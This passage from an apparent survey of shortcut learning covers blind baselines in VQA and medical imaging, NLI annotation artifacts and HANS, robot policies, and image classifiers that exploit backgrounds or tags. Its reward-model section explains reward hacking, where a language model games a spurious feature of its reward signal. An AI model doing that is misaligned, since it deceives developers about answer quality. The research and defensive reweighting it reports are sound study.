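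Some of the knowledge that lets a model answer without the image is useful. Learning that bananas are usually yellow will mostly help when someone asks about a blurry photograph, whereas learning to answer "2" to every counting question only exploits a pattern in the dataset. Both raise the blind score, and both undermine a test meant to measure vision. Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut, including knowledge of how tall refrigerators usually are. That definition seems right for a benchmark of visual understanding, but it would be a poor reason to train such knowledge out of a model.

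A blind score also doesn't show how a system uses the picture when it has one. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly with images and 40% without. It may use the picture for every question, or it may answer 40% from the text alone and use the picture only for the rest. Even a low blind score does not show that a system uses the image properly, because the shortcut could be in the image, as when a system recognizes a cow by the grass behind it.

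In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image benchmarks with the images removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing images in confident detail. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks compared when researchers explicitly told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, so accuracy without images depends on the prompt.

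The 70% to 80% figure is somewhat inflated by lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions in the version Asadi and colleagues used. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with the image would keep about 71% of its score by guessing at random without it. But guessing can't explain the whole figure. On MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, GPT-5.1 got 48% right without images and 76% with them. Asadi and colleagues list four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

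Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This deleted about three-quarters of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of three models on two of them. The method is less careful than the random-removal comparison by Brown and colleagues. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions, so the method could delete about half of a benchmark that had no shortcuts. The remaining questions are also those that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering.

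### Medical images

Models' ability to answer without the images matters more in medicine, where a high score can suggest that a system can read scans. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested GPT-5 on questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and one or more images. Without the images, its accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from 86.59% to 82.91% on those from *JAMA*. These results alone are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a good doctor could also answer some of the questions from the case description.

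They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, many of them as brief as "What is the diagnosis?". GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the images, GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is the better behaviour, and so scored only 3.4%.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, which is chance, while its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%. Medical knowledge should make a question easier when the wrong options are irrelevant, so the fall suggests that the answers given without the image depended on the familiar set of options, perhaps because the published questions were in its pretraining data.

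A model can also score well without images when it has not memorised the test questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. The underlying language model was released a year before the benchmark existed, so the test questions were new to it. On the held-out test, the trained model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, because the test questions shared patterns with the training questions.

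Other medical benchmarks vary widely in how much accuracy models lose without the image. On surgical images, *SurgCheck* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's accuracy at naming the action fell only from 79.4% to 72.6%. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), a small general model dropped from 53.9% to 36.5% on four-option medical questions, and two others fell slightly below chance. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a dataset of CT and MRI scans, text-only accuracy is near chance, as a designer would want. The small amount above chance comes mainly from medical models that choose "no pathology seen" whenever they have no image, which is right for every healthy patient.

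Removing images has a weakness as a test, because the drop in accuracy depends on how a model answers without an image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that when the general and medical models that did use X-rays were shown a picture of a cat, any answer they gave was "no". They kept their correct "no" answers and lost every correct "yes", regardless of what they had done with real X-rays.

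Lotfinia and colleagues swapped each X-ray for another patient's and kept the question. A correct answer should change if the new patient has the opposite label for the finding in question, and stay the same otherwise. Six of the eight systems they tested received images. One of these, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. Another, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it did not, so its answers depended on the image but hardly on whether the finding was present. The other four changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the label changed, and 18% to 26% when it did not. These four do use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new image contradicted them.

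Ordinary accuracy hid these differences. Over all 2,548 questions, a medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, above both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions in which the patient always had the finding, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on patients with and without a finding, removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, since doing so gets 50%. By this measure, the best multimodal system led the text-only model by 10.4 points on questions that needed the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. There is therefore little reason to trust a claim that a model outperforms radiologists until someone has tested a model without images on the same questions.

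### Robots that ignore the instruction

In VQA, the words are often the easier cue, so models ignore the picture. Robots that take spoken or written instructions can fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the words. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the left target", and outputs the robot's movements. Demonstrations are expensive to record, so people often film each task in one session, with one camera position and one background. The model can then identify the task from the picture alone, without using the instruction.

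Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on purpose in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. In one simulated task, a robot had to move a cube to a mat on its left or right. The background was brown in every training demonstration of the left task and white in every one of the right task. A policy (the trained program that controls the robot) can succeed in all of these by either reading the instruction or looking at the background, and a test with the same pairings can't show which it is doing.

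Crossing the pairs distinguishes them. The robot received the instruction for the left task in front of the white background, and the other instruction in front of the other background. The researchers recorded whether it succeeded and, separately, whether it attempted the task that matched the visual cue.

| Policy | Visual cue | Success, pairs as in training | Success, pairs crossed | Followed the cue, pairs crossed |
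|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | Camera angle | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | Camera angle | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| π0, simulated | Background | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | Background | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot | Cup colour | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot | Cup colour and a towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

π0 practically ignored the instruction whenever the picture contradicted it. SmolVLA shows why the last column is necessary. It rarely succeeded on crossed pairs in simulation, but it never went for the wrong task, so something other than the shortcut must have caused its failures. The results for the real robot come from a single trained policy per condition, with 40 crossed trials each. A coloured cup misled that policy only occasionally, while adding a blue towel to the background in one of the two tasks made it follow the picture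 every time.

These policies trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine which cue a policy uses. Replacing the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA changed how often it took the shortcut, and the replacement with the best general benchmark scores took it often. Gerigk and colleagues also tried a change in training that makes the task harder to read from the network's image features. After this change, π0 succeeded in 48% of the trials with crossed camera angles and stopped following the cue, with almost no loss on the original pairs. The task could still be decoded from the image features, so the policy had kept the cue but learned to rely on the instruction instead. The change was less reliable for π0.5, a newer version of the same policy, which still followed the cue about 90% of the time in one of three training runs.

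## Language tasks solved by surface cues

Removing the image from a VQA system's input showed how much of its score came from the question. Removing part of the input also works as a check on text-only tasks, such as *natural language inference* (NLI). An NLI system takes two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

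*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral because the caption does not mention her reasons.

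### Guessing the label from one sentence

Crowd workers for SNLI and its successor MultiNLI were given a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses gave the labels away by training fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the labels, neither classifier could have done much better than always choosing the most common label.

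| Dataset | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The matched part of MultiNLI uses the same genres as the training data, while the mismatched part uses different ones. The classifiers do almost as well on the mismatched part, even though its genres are out of distribution. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both parts in the same way, so their writing habits persist across genres.

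Many of the cues are easy to explain. Poliak and colleagues found that in SNLI, all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Most captions describe somebody doing something, so a worker can contradict nearly any of them by saying that the person is sleeping. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" signal entailment, because workers can safely write a true sentence by replacing "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail or a reason, so they are longer and contain more words like "tall" and "because". Half of all SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

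Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines used two dogs running through a field as an example, with the sample answers "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral. Every worker saw this example, so splitting the data by worker would not remove a habit it created.

Poliak and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets, and on six it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses were written by people, but datasets built in other ways also had weaknesses. In one, a program replaced a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the road the system works". The network appears to have used grammar to recognise the pairs without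 entailment.

The most extreme case was SPR, a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient". The network scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published system with access to them scored 80.6%. Much of the network's score reflects knowledge about the world, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not, whatever the premise.

### Do full models use the cues?

As with blind scores in VQA, a high hypothesis-only score does not show that a system given both sentences uses the cues. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had misclassified. They then tested three strong NLI systems of the time, all trained on full sentence pairs. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI,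 it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The other two systems showed similar or larger gaps.

They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the cues. The gaps are consistent with this but not conclusive, because examples that one classifier gets wrong may be hard for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong label. DIIN also scored 72.7% on examples that fastText got wrong, far above chance, so it must have been using the premise as well. The three systems ranked in the same order on the hard subset.

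*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tests models on a task in which they read a claim and a reason for it, then choose which of two unstated assumptions connects them. BERT reached 77%, three points below untrained people. One cue to the answer was the word "not", which appeared more often in correct assumptions than in wrong ones. To cancel such cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every assumption was right once and wrong once. All the models they tried fell to chance. Greater difficulty is a much less likely explanation for this drop than for the one on the hard subset, because the arguments stayed nearly the same.

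Deleting easy examples from a dataset is a less reliable fix. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder removes all contradictions containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly entailed or neutral, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

Some cues depend on comparing the premise and hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. With equal numbers of each label, about 96% of hypotheses made entirely of premise words are therefore entailed. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the statistical test from *Competency Problems* to SNLI and found 3,496 features that correlate with a label. High word overlap was by far the strongest.

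*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of whether NLI models had learned to treat word overlap as entailment. HANS tests for three such rules, each a special case of the one before.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
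| made of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS is a test set of 30,000 examples, made by a program that filled each of 30 sentence templates with different words 1,000 times. Half of the examples are entailments, and "neutral" and "contradiction" count as the same answer, so guessing gets 50%. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but only about 55% on HANS, little better than answering "entailment" every time. Three older networks did worse, scoring between 1% and 11% on the examples where a surface rule gives the wrong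 answer.

People also find these sentences harder than ordinary NLI examples. Crowd workers got 76% right, compared with 92% in an earlier study of MultiNLI, while three people trained in linguistics got 97%. But this difficulty does not explain BERT's pattern of errors, because the crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), whereas almost all of BERT's errors were on one of these two types.

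BERT seems to have the necessary grammar. Earlier work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, yet it scored 0% on pairs like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, where the subject and object are swapped. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data did too little to make BERT use its grammatical knowledge for inference.

By the researchers' count, the lexical overlap rule is relevant to only 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. It gives the right answer for 2,158 of them and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can get these pairs right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

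The i.i.d. test missed the problem because the 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.07% of the data. If counterexamples are equally rare in MultiNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs, it contains about six or seven. A model that gets all of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### One hundred runs of the same model

BERT's 16% accuracy on examples with misleading lexical overlap came from a single training run. To see how much that result depended on chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

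The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MultiNLI development set, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on examples with misleading lexical overlap. On examples that swapped the subject and object, one copy scored 0% and another 66%.

This is a clear case of underspecification. Based on the counts above, a copy that gets half of the overlap counterexamples right should beat one that gets none right by about three pairs out of 9,815, or 0.03 points. The scores of the 100 copies vary by 1.2 points for other reasons, which would hide a difference this small.

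The variation also limits what anyone can conclude from the first result, because the 16% could easily have been 5% or 50%. But accuracy on the other five parts of HANS was fairly consistent across runs, so the failures on subsequences and constituents were not bad luck. Even the best of the 100 copies scored only 55% on misleading overlap, about what random guessing would get.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding that the copies which did relatively well on lexical overlap and those which failed lie in separate "basins" of the loss. Moving from the weights of one kind to those of the other means passing through weights with a higher training loss. The two kinds therefore look like distinct solutions, and more training of the usual sort would probably not turn one into the other.

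### More counterexamples or better pretraining

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, so its architecture had not caused its earlier failures. Its accuracy on MultiNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the improvement.

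The perfect score partly reflects familiarity with the templates. When the researchers withheld some templates from training, BERT did well on several of them but scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The passive sentences left in training were all cases without entailment, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from them. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added examples raised accuracy on misleading pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

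Better pretraining also helps, without any extra examples. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, and BERT scored about 52% on HANS while RoBERTa scored 74.5%. The three cues that only BERT relied on were all cues for contradiction. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) attributes such gains to the few counterexamples in the training data. Pretrained models generalise better from these than models trained from scratch, but do just as badly when counterexamples are scarce. A few hundred sentence pairs that hardly affect the i.i.d. score may therefore determine how a model behaves on HANS.

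RoBERTa's advantage over BERT does not extend to every surface cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to recognise toxic comments, where mentions of a religion, race or other identity correlate with toxicity. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. On the worst of these 16 groups, RoBERTa scored 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

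### Large language models

How far current systems depend on such cues is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested their detection method on BERT and RoBERTa, older models whose cues earlier research had identified, so that they could check its results against known answers. A large language model that answers NLI questions from a prompt has not been trained only on MultiNLI's labels, so it is less likely to rely on that dataset's cues. A high score on HANS would be only weak evidence that the model avoids other cues, and the model may have seen the HANS examples in training, because they have been public since 2019.

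Tests that alter the problem are more informative, but the one that replaced answer options covered only GPT-5 and a narrow set of medical questions.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, provides indirect evidence from a task close to NLI, deciding whether a news article supports a summary of it. Several large language models agreed with the human judgement on 70% to 74% of summaries. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89%, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features. The figures imply that both models contradicted the human label on more than a fifth of the summaries. But because the annotators disagreed so often, some of those labels are probably wrong, and the models' answers may not be mistakes.

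Training a language model to explain its answers does not always make it depend less on surface cues. Ross and colleagues trained six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters, small by today's standards, on SNLI with and without explanations written by people. With few training examples, explanations made two of the three model families less dependent on the cues. With more examples, explanations tended to increase this dependence. These results may not apply to current reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because the models in the study wrote the explanation after the label.

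Developers now also use language models instead of crowd workers to write data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the 2018 experiment on NLI hypotheses from three language models, and classifiers could again predict the labels without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses also worked much better on those of the other models than on SNLI. The models' hypotheses seem to share cues that differ from those in SNLI, so testing a classifier on data from a second language model may not reveal its reliance on cues learned from the first.

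### Reward models

Surface cues can do further damage when a system that relies on them helps to train another. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use these scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning. If the score depends on a spurious feature, the language model can raise it by producing more of that feature instead of better answers, which is called reward hacking. Gehrmann describes an early case, from before reward models were trained on human preferences, in which researchers rewarded text generators for word overlap with a reference text and the generators produced clumsy sentences that scored well.

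Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person or an AI system preferred. If r is the model's score, the loss for one pair is

−ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This is the logistic loss from the discussion of gradient starvation, with the difference between the scores as the margin. The usual test measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score in held-out pairs from the same dataset, so guessing gets 50%.

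Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models for questions about images. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, they trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets, then repeated the training without the images. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
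| Trained and tested with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained with images, tested without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Trained and tested without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Almost nothing in these tests required the image. Average accuracy with images was 91.4%, but it fell to 68.1% when Li and colleagues tested each model on the other two datasets. The model with a perfect score on POVID got 47.8% on one of the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing.

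Some of this drop may reflect differences in how the datasets' builders produced and rated the answers, rather than shortcuts. To measure the part due to text, Li and colleagues split each shifted test set by whether the text-only model had answered correctly. The models trained with images were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the examples it got wrong than on those it got right. As with the "hard" NLI subset, though, the examples that one model fails on may simply be harder. The second row of the table is stronger evidence, because models trained with images could nearly match their usual accuracy without them.

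Answer length is one of the cues. The preferred answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs but only 31.5% of POVID's, so a preference for long answers learned from RLHF-V is usually wrong on POVID. Yet when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost little accuracy. POVID's builders made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones, and these answers could often be identified by descriptions irrelevant to the question.

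Li and colleagues then used the text-only model to correct the training. They trained it alongside the main model and multiplied the main model's loss on each pair by

L_text / (L_main + L_text),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text settles a pair easily, with a text loss of 0.05 against a main loss of 0.45, the weight is 0.1. If the text misleads and the losses are 1.5 and 0.5, the weight is 0.75. Accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while i.i.d. accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, so choosing by the i.i.d. score would have kept the worse version.

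The standard and reweighted reward models also differed when used to select answers. The researchers had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question, used a reward model to pick the best, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers on three benchmarks. Selection with the standard reward models lowered the score in three of nine cases. The standard model trained on RLHF-V had an i.i.d. accuracy of 87.0%, yet selecting with it reduced the score on the benchmark MM-Vet from 43.4 without selection to 39.9. Selection with the reweighted models improved the score in all nine cases.

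Benchmarks for reward models may contain similar cues. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a six-part collection of human preferences, and found surface features that predict the preferred or rejected answer in five of the parts. Length and formatting were prominent in several, and Markdown headers were a cue in the part on factual accuracy. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, but refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so that feature may be a legitimate part of the task rather than a spurious cue. They did not test whether any reward model uses these features.

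## Backgrounds, textures and hospital marks in image classification

A researcher can hide the premise from an NLI model because the premise and the hypothesis are separate sentences. In a photograph, the object and its surroundings share one grid of pixels, so finding out which of them a classifier used takes more work. Researchers edit the image and see whether the answer changes, test the classifier on images from another source, or calculate which pixels contributed most to its output.

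These methods support different conclusions. If covering a logo changes the model's prediction, the logo influenced it, provided the edit changed nothing else relevant. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital shows how much worse the model performs there, but it can have several causes. A map of influential pixels can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test, but the cue must still be edited to confirm that it affects the prediction.

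### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles. They trained networks on the backgrounds alone, with the object covered, and these networks classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds can help predict the class, but not that a network trained on full images uses them. The same limit applies to a high score from a blind model.

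To test ordinary networks, the researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The table compares two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
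| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Loss due to the background's class | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original images, but the second network's accuracy depends more than twice as much on the background's class. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but did not find it. Training on finer classes reduced the loss in accuracy by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

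The middle row is an important control. Pasting an object onto a suitable background lowered the first network's score by 14 points, probably in large part because of rough edges and other traces of editing. Without this control, researchers would have compared only the original images with the random backgrounds and blamed the background for the whole 20-point loss.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over a large collection of backgrounds, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error. Even so, the most misleading insect background alone made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

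Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. As networks improved on this i.i.d. benchmark, they therefore also got somewhat better at recognising the objects themselves.

### Texture against shape

A classifier can also rely on a feature of the object that people mostly ignore. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture, such as fur. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which have little or no texture. But the networks had not been trained on such images, so the unfamiliar format could explain the result.

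The researchers therefore made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, using a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture.

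When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the repainted images were hard to recognise.

ImageNet scores reveal little of this preference, because texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet images. The study included BagNet-9, a network that processes images only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot use an object's overall shape. The correct class was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

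The researchers then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. Trained and tested on these images, BagNet-9 scored only 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0% and now classified by shape in 81% of the conflicts. ResNet-50's design had therefore not prevented it from learning shape. But its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 60.2%, against 76.1% after standard training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet raised it to 76.7%.

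Elephant skin is part of an elephant, so texture is a less obvious shortcut than grass behind a cow. Texture becomes spurious when the shift affects it more than shape. The network trained on repainted images did better under almost all the distortions Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and contrast changes, but worse on blurred images.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers often call a model that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to understand human language. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans responded to the facial expressions of the people questioning him, and could not answer when he didn't see their faces.

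Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a horse classifier that relied on a similar shortcut. It used Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image, and was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing that such tags were distinctive of horse pictures.

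The tag came to light through *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through a classifier and divides its output f(x) among the input pixels. Each pixel p receives a relevance score R_p, and the scores add up to the output:

Σ R_p = f(x).

A map of the scores for a horse picture showed them concentrated in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Because the rest of each picture stayed the same, these edits were strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

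A deep neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs also had excellent test accuracy on horses. Its map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output. The test scores did not reveal this difference between the two classifiers, presumably because the test photographs had the same tags.

Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar maps. For the horse classifier it found four groups, based on a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide picture. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, which had learned to use padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders of other pictures, and around an aeroplane this padding is usually plain blue. Changing the padding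 method strongly affected the network's answers. People had already looked through the maps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut.

Failing to find a shortcut in such maps is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy on datasets with very strong spurious correlations and found that it struggled when the features were complex or there were few exceptions to the correlation. The maps also show where in an image a classifier responds, but not which feature it responds to. A bright patch over an elephant would look much the same whether the network was using the animal's shape or its skin texture.

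### Familiar and unfamiliar cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, varied where the images came from instead of editing them. They used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when an animal sets them off, so nearly every picture from one location has the same background. They trained a network to name the animals at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region. The table gives error rates.

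| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Errors more than doubled at new locations, although the test sets from familiar and new locations contained similar proportions of each species. Adding training images from the familiar locations helped little. With cropped images, using the full training set instead of a quarter of it raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Detecting animals was less of a problem than identifying their species, and average precision for detection fell from about 77 to 71.

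One plausible shortcut is the location. Each camera saw its own mix of species, so a network that recognised a hillside could favour the animals often photographed there. Cropping out most of the background only halved the gap, from 22 points to 11, which suggests that location is not the whole explanation. Even with the crops, the error rate more than doubled at new cameras. However, some background remains in the crops, and the new cameras also differ in lighting, angle and model, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor contributes. It does show that a biologist setting up a new camera should expect such a network to make more errors there. *WildIng* (2026) still uses pictures from this collection, together with others from the Serengeti, to test whether classifiers work in a new region.

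### Pneumonia at three hospitals

A medical image classifier can rely on signs of which hospital an image came from, much as a photo classifier can rely on a familiar hillside. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

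They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All test images came from patients who were not in the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on the same source | Tested on the other large source | Tested on Indiana |
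|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

When tested separately on each hospital's images, the combined classifier scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. These scores are about the same as those of the classifiers trained at a single hospital, even though the combined classifier appears far better overall.

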